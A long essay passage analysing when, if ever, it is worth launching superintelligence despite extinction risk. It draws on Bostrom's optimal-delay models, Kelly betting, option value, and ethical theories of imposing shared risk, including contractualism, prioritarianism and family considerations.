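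## Does it matter that the choice can be repeated or postponed?

Small risks may even out over a lifetime, but the economist Paul Samuelson warned against relying on this too readily. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he described offering some lunch companions a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets.

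The series has an average gain of $5,000, and the colleague would lose money only if he won 33 tosses or fewer, a chance of about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson nevertheless called the colleague's answer a fallacy. He proved that under expected utility theory, someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they could reach during the series must also refuse the series. Before the last toss, whatever has happened so far, the colleague faces one bet of the kind he refuses, so he would rather stop after 99. The 99th toss is then the last, so he would refuse it too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier toss, back to the first.

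Samuelson thought people who gave this answer had misunderstood the law of large numbers. With more tosses, the average result per toss gets closer to $50, but the total becomes less predictable, and the largest possible loss grows from $100 to $10,000. Insurance companies reduce risk by dividing it among many people, but adding more bets doesn't divide the risk. If 100 people shared the colleague's series equally, each would gain $50 on average, the same as from a single bet, and would almost never lose money.

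The proof is correct, but it may not apply to the colleague. He refused the bet only at his current wealth, and the proof holds only if he would also refuse it when he was anywhere from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer. That would be strange, because Rabin's argument about small bets implies that anyone who did so would also have to refuse some bets with enormous prizes.

He may also have cared about losses as such. In 1995, the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler considered someone for whom each dollar lost counts as much as two and a half dollars gained. This person scores one bet at 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25 and refuses it. Two bets judged together have a one-quarter chance of winning $400, a one-half chance of winning $100 and a one-quarter chance of losing $200, so the same person scores them at +25. Buchak's theory gives a similar result for someone with r(p) = p² who values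 every dollar equally. That person scores one bet at −$25, three bets together at about +$9 and the whole series at about $4,150.

So the colleague could want the series and refuse the single bet without contradicting himself. His refusal is harder to defend if he expects to meet many such bets over his life, because he could treat each one as part of a series. But this works only if he can keep betting after a loss, which he can't do when the stake is his life or everyone's.

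### Double or nothing

Suppose a gambler has a 51% chance of doubling everything they own and a 49% chance of losing it all. The average result is 1.02 times the stake, so someone who goes by the average should accept, and should accept again after each win. After ten rounds, the average is 1.02¹⁰, or 1.22 times the original stake. But the chance of having anything left is 0.51¹⁰, or 0.12%. The whole average comes from that outcome, in which the gambler has 1,024 times the original stake.

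In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would take a bet with a 51% chance of gaining a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything would disappear. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided that the second Earth really doubled the total value. Cowen asked whether repeating the bet wouldn't lead to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

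His answer is consistent for someone who thinks two Earths are exactly twice as good as one. But such a person never has a reason to stop, because each extra round raises the expected number of Earths, and someone who never stops is certain to lose everything. A very small departure from this way of valuing worlds is enough to justify refusing even the first round. A curvature of 0.03 over the number of Earths would do it, and so would slight extra weight on the bad outcome.

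### Staking a fraction

With money, the same odds allow a much safer strategy. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what fraction of their wealth a gambler should stake on each bet to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. For a bet that doubles or loses the stake and has a probability p of winning, the fraction is

f = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

With a 51% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 2% of their money. After ten losses in a row, they would still have 82% of it. Growth is slow, at about 0.02% per bet, but over a long enough series a gambler who follows the rule will almost certainly end up richer than one who always stakes some other fraction. Someone who stakes more than about 4% will typically lose money over time, even though every bet is favourable on average.

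The Kelly rule is the same as maximizing expected utility with Bernoulli's logarithmic curve. Someone who values every dollar equally still gets the highest average by staking everything, so the rule doesn't refute Bankman-Fried. Samuelson spent years arguing against the idea that everyone should follow the rule just because it usually wins in the long run.

The rule can only work for stakes that people can divide, as gamblers can divide their money. A gambler who stakes 2% of their remaining money on each bet still has 13% of the original sum after losing 100 bets in a row. But a 2% risk of killing everyone puts all later bets at stake too. If humanity took 100 separate risks of this size, it would have a 13% chance of surviving them all and an 87% chance of extinction.

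People can split some technological gambles into smaller steps. A country can build one nuclear reactor before it builds fifty, and a company can release a product in one city first. Much AI research also consists of separate projects, and people can learn from one before starting the next. Splitting a gamble reduces the amount at risk only if the harm from a failed step stays small. Even a small trial of a system that could spread out of control puts everything at risk.

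### If every generation had accepted

If the life-expectancy argument is sound today, earlier generations could have used it too. A critic of Bostrom's paper objected that they would then have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. If five generations in a row had each accepted a 30% risk of killing everyone, humanity's chance of surviving all five would have been 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

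Even a low chance of success could have been enough. An experiment might have had a 1% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, a 30% chance of killing everyone and a 69% chance of leaving them with the 40 years they had. The average outcome is 14 + 27.6 = 41.6 years, which is more than 40, so people who counted only their own average years should have gone ahead.

A defender of the argument can reply that no earlier generation, including those that tried alchemists' elixirs, had even a 1% chance of success. The defender might add that a successful generation would have no reason to gamble again, so a long series of gambles would occur only if the earlier ones brought nothing.

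The first reply is fair, though it depends on each generation judging its chances soberly. The second doesn't work if people count every year equally. Someone who already has 1,400 years and is offered 14,000 has a break-even risk of 90%, so a successful first gamble would just lead to another. At a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk for the same offer is only about 2%. The objection is therefore strong against the undiscounted average but much weaker against the discounted one.

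### How long should people wait?

A generation with a promising but dangerous technology can delay using it without giving it up for ever. To work out when waiting stops being worth the deaths it involves, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate.

Let p0 be the risk if people launch superintelligence today, and let r be the rate at which that risk falls. (If it falls by 5% a year, r is −ln 0.95, or 0.0513.) After t years, the risk is p0·e^(−rt), and the chance that a person alive today is still alive is e^(−m0·t), where m0 is the mortality hazard before the launch. With m1 as the hazard after a successful launch, average remaining life is

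E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1.

The first part counts the years people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of living to see it by the chance that it succeeds and by the years success would bring. The average is highest when its slope is zero, which happens when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

Setting p0·e^(−rt) equal to p* and solving for t gives Bostrom's formula for the best delay:

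t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If p0 is already below p*, the best delay is zero.

For example, suppose that the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its current level. In the first year of waiting, it falls by about 2.5 percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have gained a long life from an immediate launch, so the loss from delay is about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly better. Once the risk has fallen to 32%, another year would lower it by only 1.6 points, while the loss would be about 1.7 points. The small extra benefit of living through the year makes up the difference. With Bostrom's hazards of 1/40 and 1/1,400, this break-even point comes after about 8.8 years.

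The table compares that launch date with three others:

| Launch after | Risk at launch | People alive today who die before the launch | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 0% | 700 years |
| 8.8 years | 32% | 20% | 774 years |
| 20 years | 18% | 39% | 713 years |
| 40 years | 6% | 63% | 507 years |

Waiting 20 years reduces the risk of killing everyone from 50% to 18%, but it gives only a slightly better average lifespan than launching at once, so there is little reason to choose between these dates on the average alone. Someone who thinks it is even somewhat worse for everyone to die together than for the same number of people to die separately could wait much longer than 8.8 years and give up little average lifespan.

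Bostrom gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year or less, people should launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little. If it falls by 10% a year, they should wait 9.4 years, but if it falls by 90% a year, only 1.7, because the safety work is soon done. Delays are longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. A commenter who recalculated the table found an error in one printed figure. With a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay is 31.4 years, not 14.3.

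Parts of the table support Haggstrom's complaint that Bostrom argues for rushing ahead. For example, if safety research achieves nothing, the best choice in the table is to launch at once at a 95% risk. But whenever the starting risk is at least 50% and falls by at least 10% a year, the best choice is to wait, usually for a few years.

Discounting can lengthen or shorten the delay. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, a 3% discount rate raises the best delay from 8.8 years to about 15, when the remaining risk is 23%, because the long life after a successful launch is worth less. If that life is also twice as good, the best delay falls to under six years, because people are impatient for it to begin. Even an infinitely good life would not justify launching immediately at every risk. With these rates, people should still wait if the risk is above 52%, since waiting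 improves their chance of reaching that life.

The delays are fairly short mainly because Bostrom counts the deaths of individuals as the harm of waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* counts the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If Bostrom's formula used that chance instead, at 0.1% a year until a successful launch removed it, it would give a launch risk of about 2% and a delay of more than 60 years in the same example.

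### Why a late pause may be worth more

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. He divides development into the time before such a system is ready and any pause between that point and its full deployment. In one scenario, the risk falls during the pause at these rates:

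- 70% a year for the first 0.3 years
- 25% a year for the next year
- 5% a year for five more years
- 2% a year after that.

A risk of 50% would fall to 35% in under four months and to 26% after 1.3 years, but it would take another five years to reach 20%. With Bostrom's middle values for discounting and curvature, people should pause for less than four months if the risk starts at 5%, for 1.3 years if it starts at 50% and for 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. They should end the pause roughly when the fast progress ends.

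This gives them a reason to hurry beforehand. If the system would normally be ready in five years but people could build it at once, the best plan at a 50% starting risk is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch at a 26% risk instead of the 20% they would reach by taking the full five years, but five years sooner.

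The advice depends on rates invented to illustrate the idea. It also assumes that the system is harmless until its launch, but it might escape during testing or a rival might steal it. If rushing leaves developers with a system they understand less well, the risk at the start of the pause could be much higher than in the model.

Bostrom warns that a period with nearly superintelligent AI might be unusually dangerous. People could use it to make biological weapons, for example. That would make waiting riskier and shorten the best pause. If instead medicine cut death rates to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause at a 50% starting risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 at a 3% discount rate, and to almost 15 at 1.5%.

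How a pause comes about also matters. A developer ahead of its competitors can use its lead to do extra safety work, and this pause ends when others catch up. A government ban could last longer, but it could also drive the work into secret or military programmes. If computing hardware kept improving during a ban, AI might advance very suddenly when the ban ended. An early pause might also seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good.

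### Testing before the launch

In the models so far, people know the risk. Bostrom also considers what they should do if they don't know it but can learn from safety tests. When the system first exists, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Developers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that the system fails a test equals its current risk.

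The average risk has fallen from 50% to 40% by the first test. It then falls to about 24% if the system passes, because a safe system was more likely to pass, or rises to about 64% if it fails. A single pass is only modest evidence of safety, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would usually pass too.

People should decide in advance how to respond to test results rather than fix a launch date. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15% to 17%. Testing improves expected utility in both. But it is useful only if the people in charge would delay after a failed test, and a company with competitors close behind might not.

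### Would the best time ever come?

One commenter on Bostrom's paper suspected that following the model would delay the launch forever. If the best choice today is to wait three years, and people next year again have 40 years left on average, then waiting three years should again be the best choice in a new calculation.

That would be true if the risk stayed the same, but in the model it falls as time passes. After one year of waiting in the earlier example, the risk is 47.5% instead of 50%, and the formula gives a remaining wait of 7.8 years instead of 8.8. The target stays at 32%, so the wait shortens by one year each year. If safety research stalled, or if researchers discovered that the danger was greater than they had thought, the launch date would move back, and the delay would be sensible.

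Real people might still put off the launch forever. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of the cold water. Each generation of decision-makers may also be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, by which time others with the same reasons will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body that could freely set the date.

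### Keeping the choice open

Waiting can be valuable even if it makes the technology no safer. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered development that would permanently destroy a natural area. They showed that if people will later learn more about what the area is worth, they have an extra reason not to develop it yet, even if they aren't averse to risk. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping such a choice open.

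For example, a government might be considering a dam that would bring $100 million but flood a valley worth either $40 million or $140 million, both equally likely. The valley's average value is $90 million, so a simple comparison favors building. But if a year's study would reveal the true value, the government could build the dam in one case and keep the valley in the other, for an average of $120 million. Waiting is the better choice unless the delay costs more than $20 million. If engineers could easily remove the dam and restore the valley, the government could build at once and correct a mistake later.

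Information has this kind of value only if it could change the decision. Suppose that the risk of launching superintelligence is either 10% or 90%, with equal probability, that research could reveal which within a year, and that safety work can't reduce it. Someone who counts all 1,400 years equally should launch in either case, because both risks are below the break-even risk of 97%, so waiting a year for the research would be a loss. At a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk is 44%, so launching is worthwhile only if the risk turns out to be 10%. Launching at once is then worth about 16 discounted years, never launching about 18, and waiting for the result before deciding more than 23, even after allowing for people who die during the year.

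Delaying a launch keeps the choice open for society, but people who die during the delay lose it irreversibly, and a permanent ban would take the choice away from everyone. Option value is therefore a reason to wait only while people are learning something useful.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to new technology in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a technology such as generative AI raises productivity in many sectors of the economy but may cause serious harm, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to go back. Society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster if no disaster occurs.

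If a technology is equally likely to be safe or to have a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year, ten years without a disaster reduce the probability that it is dangerous from 50% to about 26%, so people can then reasonably use it more widely.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This happens if the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, because a more powerful technology then does more harm when it goes wrong. In Jones's simpler model, faster growth instead makes a given risk of extinction more worth taking. The results differ partly because Jones's society can only leave the AI running or switch it off, while Acemoglu and Lensman's can start with the sectors where mistakes would do least damage.

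This approach suits harms that stay within one sector, such as fraud in banking or errors in hospitals. It offers much less protection if the first serious failure could kill everyone, because the absence of earlier disasters might be weak evidence of what a more capable system would do. Even for limited harms, Acemoglu and Lensman expect companies to adopt the technology too quickly, since they receive the profits and other people bear part of the damage.

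## May one gamble be taken on everyone's behalf?

People can usually avoid a dangerous gamble by turning it down, but they cannot opt out of one that might kill everyone. Whoever decides to take that gamble is also betting other people's lives. Life-expectancy calculations do not account for this difference because they are based only on each person's chance of dying.

Suppose one technology has a 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, while another is certain to kill a random 10% of them. The expected number of deaths is 820 million either way, and each person has a 10% chance of dying. Someone who thinks only about their own survival has no reason to prefer either technology, and neither does a planner who adds up everyone's expected years of life.

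This is why Jones treats the two risks as equivalent in his 2023 models. He adds that many people feel the risks shouldn't count equally, and that taking this feeling into account could lower the acceptable risk of extinction.

### Killing 97% of people

Bostrom's simplest model has the same feature. In footnote 21 of the version he posted online, he says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. Using that interpretation, a commenter proposed killing 97% of people now so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the proposal scores higher in the model. The commenter expected almost everyone to find it morally reprehensible.

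The commenter then argued that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse than the deal. The deal would leave about 250 million survivors, who could have descendants, while extinction would leave nobody. So anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the deal, which is already horrible. It would still be unacceptable if the victims were chosen at random, or in whole groups of friends and relatives so that fewer survivors were bereaved.

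Bostrom replied that two choices can differ morally even if their numbers match. Killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that letting technological progress continue is not. He also pointed out that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal results, and some egalitarians care about the results.

His point about killing is more useful to a government that declines to stop a project than to the company that launches it, since launching is also an act. But it does weaken the comparison. Much of the horror of the deal comes from deliberately killing some people to benefit others, which nobody does in a shared gamble. A closer parallel would be a medicine that everyone takes and that unpredictably kills 97% of them and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would surely refuse to hand out that medicine too, so the commenter still has a case without the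 deliberate killing.

### Fair chances and equal results

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's prospects. He assumed that individuals and society should both follow expected utility theory, and that society should be indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If people care only about their own survival, each is indifferent between a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of a randomly chosen 10% of people, so on Harsanyi's assumptions society must be indifferent too.

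In 1967, another economist, Peter Diamond, objected that this leaves out fairness. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, use a version of his example in which a coin toss affects two people, here called Ann and Ben:

| Arrangement | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die |
| Fair lottery | Ann lives, Ben dies | Ben lives, Ann dies |
| Fixed choice | Ann lives, Ben dies | Ann lives, Ben dies |

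On average, one person survives under each arrangement, so Harsanyi's sum is the same for both. Diamond thought the lottery was better than the fixed choice because it gives Ben a chance. If the planner thinks Ann's survival is as good as Ben's, this preference violates the sure-thing principle. One of them lives however the coin lands, so the lottery never produces a better result than the fixed choice. Diamond concluded that the principle was unsuitable for choices on behalf of society.

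His objection is a good reason to reject a technology that would kill people known in advance. It doesn't distinguish a 10% chance of extinction from the death of a random 10% of people, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way.

Someone who cares about equal results, as Bostrom's egalitarians do, can distinguish the shared fate from the lottery in the table, but surprisingly prefers the shared fate, because it always leaves Ann and Ben equal. This preference can be strong. The economist Marc Fleurbaey's method for comparing unequal outcomes replaces each outcome with the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it. If a planner calculates that level by averaging the square roots of people's welfare and squaring the result, with 1 for living and 0 for dying, the random death of 10% of people scores 0.9² = 0.81, while a 10% chance of extinction scores 0.9.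 The planner would even prefer that chance of extinction to the certain death of 6% of people, which scores 0.94² ≈ 0.88. Hardly anyone would make that choice for the sake of equality, so dislike of unequal results can't be all that matters.

Giving people equal chances also conflicts with avoiding large disasters. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney proved that a preference for equal risks implies a willingness to gamble with the number of deaths. For example, if one person is certain to die and another is completely safe, exactly one person will die. Giving each of them an independent 50% risk is fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does.

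Keeney assumed that people's risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) drops this assumption and finds that making risks more equal can make disasters larger or smaller, depending on how the risks are linked. Suppose two people each have a three-in-eight chance of dying. Their risks could be linked so that either both die or neither does, with a three-in-eight chance that both die, or so that they never die together, with a six-in-eight chance that exactly one dies. Both cases are equally fair and have the same expected number of deaths.

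In a population of billions, whether people's risks are linked matters far more than whether they are shared fairly. If everyone faced an independent 10% risk of death, the death toll would almost certainly be within 100,000 of 820 million. Keeney's conflict is more relevant to trying a dangerous technology in one city first, where residents bear more than their share of the risk but a failure might kill only them.

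A planner who wants to avoid catastrophe for its own sake also has to accept a higher risk of death for each person. Choosing the random death of 11% of people over a 10% chance of extinction raises that risk from 10% to 11% and adds 82 million deaths on average. Everyone would have reason to object if they thought only of themselves.

People sometimes accept a higher chance of a partial loss to reduce the chance of a total one. For example, the US president and vice president avoid flying together. If each flight had a 1% chance of crashing, separate flights would almost double the chance of losing at least one, from 1% to 1.99%, but cut the chance of losing both from 1% to 0.01%. The country accepts this because it needs one of them to survive. Humanity has a similar reason to avoid extinction if it matters that there are people in the future.

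### What surveys find about large disasters

Surveys give only limited support to the feeling Jones mentions. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of how people judge risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, people tended to accept the possibility of a larger disaster. Three found the opposite and three were mixed.

In one study, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were.

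Two other studies come closer to the choice between a fixed number of deaths and a risk to everyone. Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and a separate one-in-100 risk of death for each member. Of the 118, 100 chose the certain death, which *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* interprets as aversion to catastrophe. But when Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the separate risks.

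Wording affects these answers, as it did with lung cancer. In a question by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme leaves 400 dead for certain, while the other has a two-thirds chance of leaving all 600 dead and a one-third chance of saving everyone. 78% chose the gamble when the question mentioned only deaths, but 72% chose the certain result when it mentioned only lives saved. James Druckman later gave people both descriptions at once, and 43% chose the certain result.

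Some people who accept larger disasters are probably trying to be fair. Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders and a limited supply of serum. Equal doses would give everyone a 10% risk of death, while larger doses for the 50 northerners would cut their risk to 5% and raise the southerners' to 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, and nearly everyone chose the option they considered fairer.

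Other reasons are less respectable. People's concern tends to grow more slowly than the number of deaths, so 1,000 deaths may seem less than ten times as bad as 100. Someone who reasons this way will underrate large disasters, and few people would defend this reasoning once they noticed it.

These studies are weak evidence about extinction. Most involved risks to fewer than 1,000 people, and even the largest involved 200 million deaths, which would leave most of humanity alive. The kind of danger may matter too. One study of nuclear power found aversion to catastrophe, but a study of road accidents did not. An AI disaster seems more like a nuclear accident, since it is unfamiliar and most people could do little to protect themselves.

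### A gamble that is better for each person

According to contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is right only if we can justify it to each individual, so small benefits to many people don't add up to outweigh one person's death. Johann Frick extended the theory to risk in 2015. His view, ex ante contractualism, is that we should compare people's complaints about their prospects before anyone knows the outcome.

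Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the view with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save all of them but permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the prospects for each child are:

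- safer vaccine: 8
- riskier vaccine: 0.999 × 10 = 9.99.

Someone who cared only about one child would choose the riskier vaccine for that child. Frick argues that we may therefore choose it for all one million children. About 1,000 of them will die, but we could have told each child beforehand that we were doing what was best for them.

Ex post contractualists look at the results instead. They reply that some child will almost certainly die if the riskier vaccine is used, and that this child has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. They would choose the safer vaccine.

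Rüger takes their side, using a case about 26 hostages in glass boxes. We have to choose whether a villain shoots one hostage, whose box is ordinary glass, or shoots at the other 25, whose thicker glass will save their lives but not prevent disfiguring injuries. The injuries would reduce each victim's welfare from 10 to 9.5. If we can see who is in the ordinary box, both kinds of contractualist would save that person's life.

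Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's prospects are then worth 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, if the villain shoots one person, and about 9.52 if he injures 25. Frick's view then implies that we should let one hostage die. Rüger doesn't see why making the boxes opaque should make that right, since one person still dies to spare others a much smaller harm.

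This is a serious objection to ex ante contractualism as a complete theory, but it has less force against a shared gamble. The vaccine and hostage cases both involve sacrificing someone for other people's benefit. With a 10% chance of extinction, either nobody dies or everyone does, so no survivor benefits from anyone else's death. A contractualist who looks at results might object more strongly to the death of a random 10% of people than to this gamble.

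However, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that views like Frick's can't explain why society owes compensation to the victims of useful but risky activities. A society can still decide to compensate people for harms such as vaccine injuries, but if a shared gamble ended in extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

### When nobody knows how cautious others are

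Frick's argument also assumes that we know which gamble is best for each person. Someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight may prefer a different gamble from the one with the highest expected utility, and if Buchak is right, that preference isn't a mistake.

In 2017, Buchak proposed a rule for making risky choices on other people's behalf, which Mogensen discusses. Under this rule, we should use a person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume that they are as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger should therefore choose a certain 40 years of life over an even chance of 100. Buchak argues that we shouldn't impose our own taste for risk on other people, and that nobody could reasonably reject a choice made this way as too risky.

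The rule still allows large risks when the prize is very large. Even at the limit Buchak suggests, the break-even risk for Bostrom's choice is 75% without discounting. The rule is also one-sided, because a dying patient who would gladly have gambled also loses something when a doctor chooses the safe option for them. This matters more for a technology that might save many dying people.

Choosing for a group raises a further problem, because we can apply risk aversion to each person's prospects or to the total, and the results can differ. With a risk function of p², each person values a 90% chance of survival at 0.9² = 0.81 of a full life, whether they would die alone or with everyone else. If we add up these individual values, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as killing a random 10% of people. If we add up the lives first, the random deaths score 0.9, because 90% of people are certain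 to survive, while the extinction risk still scores 0.81.

Mogensen thinks respect for other people's attitudes requires us to start with each person rather than with the total. He compares two ways of giving lottery prizes to two cautious people. The two arrangements produce the same total welfare whichever ticket wins, but both people prefer the arrangement in which one of them gets a million for certain and the other gets a small chance of five million. Someone who looks only at totals could choose the arrangement that both people like less.

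Pettigrew replied that we have to justify only the attitude to risk we adopt, and that a moral theory can settle how to value the outcomes. Mogensen doubts that this would satisfy two people who had both wanted the other arrangement. Mogensen seems right about what respect requires. If he is, deferring to people's caution is a reason to demand a lower risk, but it can't explain why dying together would be worse than dying separately.

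### Who gains from haste

A gamble can raise average life expectancy and still be bad for many of the people who have to take it. Bostrom accepts that the best time to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, and the old and ill may not live to see a safer one. Waiting does less harm to young people with comfortable lives.

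The table applies his go/no-go choice to people with different numbers of years left, assuming that they know exactly how long they have and that success would give everyone an average of 1,400 years:

| Years left without a launch | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 94% | 7% | 53% |
| 60 | 96% | 15% | 57% |
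| 40 | 97% | 28% | 64% |
| 20 | 99% | 54% | 77% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 86% | 93% |

Without discounting, everyone would accept an enormous risk. At a 3% discount rate, a launch with a 25% risk would be good for someone with 40 years left and very bad for a child with 80. Under ex ante contractualism, we must be able to justify the gamble to each person, so the child's break-even risk of 7% matters more than the average. The last column shows why poverty and illness make such a difference, since a child whose life would become twice as good has a break-even risk of 53%.

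These figures concern people's own interests, which may differ from their opinions. Bostrom notes that an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and that groups may disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### Priority to the worse off

Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since the people who would gain most from haste are often the worst off. Poor countries have younger populations, but their life expectancy is so much lower that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

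Suppose that half of a population has five years left to live and half has 60, and that a launch has a 50% risk. At a 3% discount rate, each older person gains about 11.6 discounted years on average and each younger person loses about 11.5. These gains and losses almost cancel out, so the decision depends on which group deserves priority, and even a small extra weight on one group's interests can settle it.

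If being badly off means having few years left, the older group is worse off. If it means having lived only a short time, the younger group is. Bostrom rejects the second standard with an example of two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless treated. The treatment would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived fewer years so far. It seems fairer to compare whole lives, and without the treatment both would live 30 years.

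In rich countries, comparing whole lives doesn't clearly favour the young either. If life expectancy keeps rising as it has recently, today's children will live longer than people now about 80. The pattern is less clear in poor countries, because many children die in infancy.

The strongest case for giving priority to the young is the "fair innings" argument from medical ethics, that everyone should have the chance to live a normal lifespan. A 75-year-old has already lived roughly that long, while a failed launch would deny a 15-year-old the chance. Bostrom distinguishes this argument from the "full cup" stance, which is about how much later years are worth. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would be longer too, but a full cup would still be about 70 years.

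His reply to the full-cup stance is that old age could become healthy, but this doesn't answer the fair-innings argument. A person can agree that a 75-year-old would greatly enjoy another century and still think that a 15-year-old should first have the chance to reach 75.

In arguing for speed, Bostrom also considers how badly off people would be if nobody launched superintelligence. But a failed launch would change who is worst off. A ten-year-old it killed would have lived only ten years, fewer than almost anyone who now dies of old age or disease. A planner who gives priority to people with the shortest lives therefore has a reason to wait, even though more old people will die before the launch.

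## Does caring about family make the gamble more or less acceptable?

One critic complained that Bostrom's life-expectancy argument suits someone over 60 who has cancer and no family.

Bostrom briefly discusses family and thinks its overall effect on when people would want a launch is "roughly a wash". An old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while a young person may accept an earlier one for a grandparent who would otherwise die before it. He is also unsure whether friendship favors an earlier or later launch, since the very old have outlived many of their friends and the very young haven't made many yet.

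### Adding up a family's years

Suppose a grandparent has 10 years left and success would give them 1,400. If the grandparent cares only about their own life, their break-even risk is 1 − 10/1,400, or 99.3%. If they care equally about a grandchild with 70 years left, the two have 80 years to lose, and success would give them 2,800 in total. The break-even risk is then 1 − 80/2,800, or 97.1%.

| Whose years the grandparent counts | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate |
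|---|---|---|
| Only their own | 99.3% | 73% |
| Both equally | 97.1% | 42% |
| Both, with the grandchild's counting double | 96.4% | 31% |
| Only the grandchild's | 95% | 10% |

Without discounting, love for the grandchild hardly changes the answer, because the grandchild would also gain an enormous number of years. If success brings everyone the same lifespan, caring about other people can only move someone's break-even risk towards those people's own break-even risks. A person who refuses a 30% risk for the sake of their family must therefore either discount the future or have a reason that this calculation omits.

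Discounting makes concern for family affect the decision much more, but it doesn't explain every refusal to gamble. At a 3% discount rate, a parent with 40 years left has a break-even risk of 28%. Caring equally about a child with 70 years left lowers it to 19%, so the parent should still accept a 10% risk.

We can test Bostrom's claim about when to launch with his formula for the best delay. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the grandparent would launch at once and the grandchild would wait about 17 years. If they count each other's years equally, without discounting, both should launch at once, because the grandparent loses more from each year of delay than the grandchild gains. If both count the grandchild's years double, they should wait almost four years. At a 3% discount rate, they should wait seven years if they count the years equally and 16 if they count the grandchild's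 double. A real family might wait longer, because the formula's constant death rate gives a healthy child an unrealistically high 13% chance of dying within ten years.

So parents' love for their children and children's love for their parents cancel out only if they are equally strong. If parents care more, family feeling favours delay. Bostrom notes another small effect in the same direction. A planner who gives priority to the old because they are worse off also gives extra weight to old people's loved ones, who are mostly younger.

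### Why a parent might still refuse

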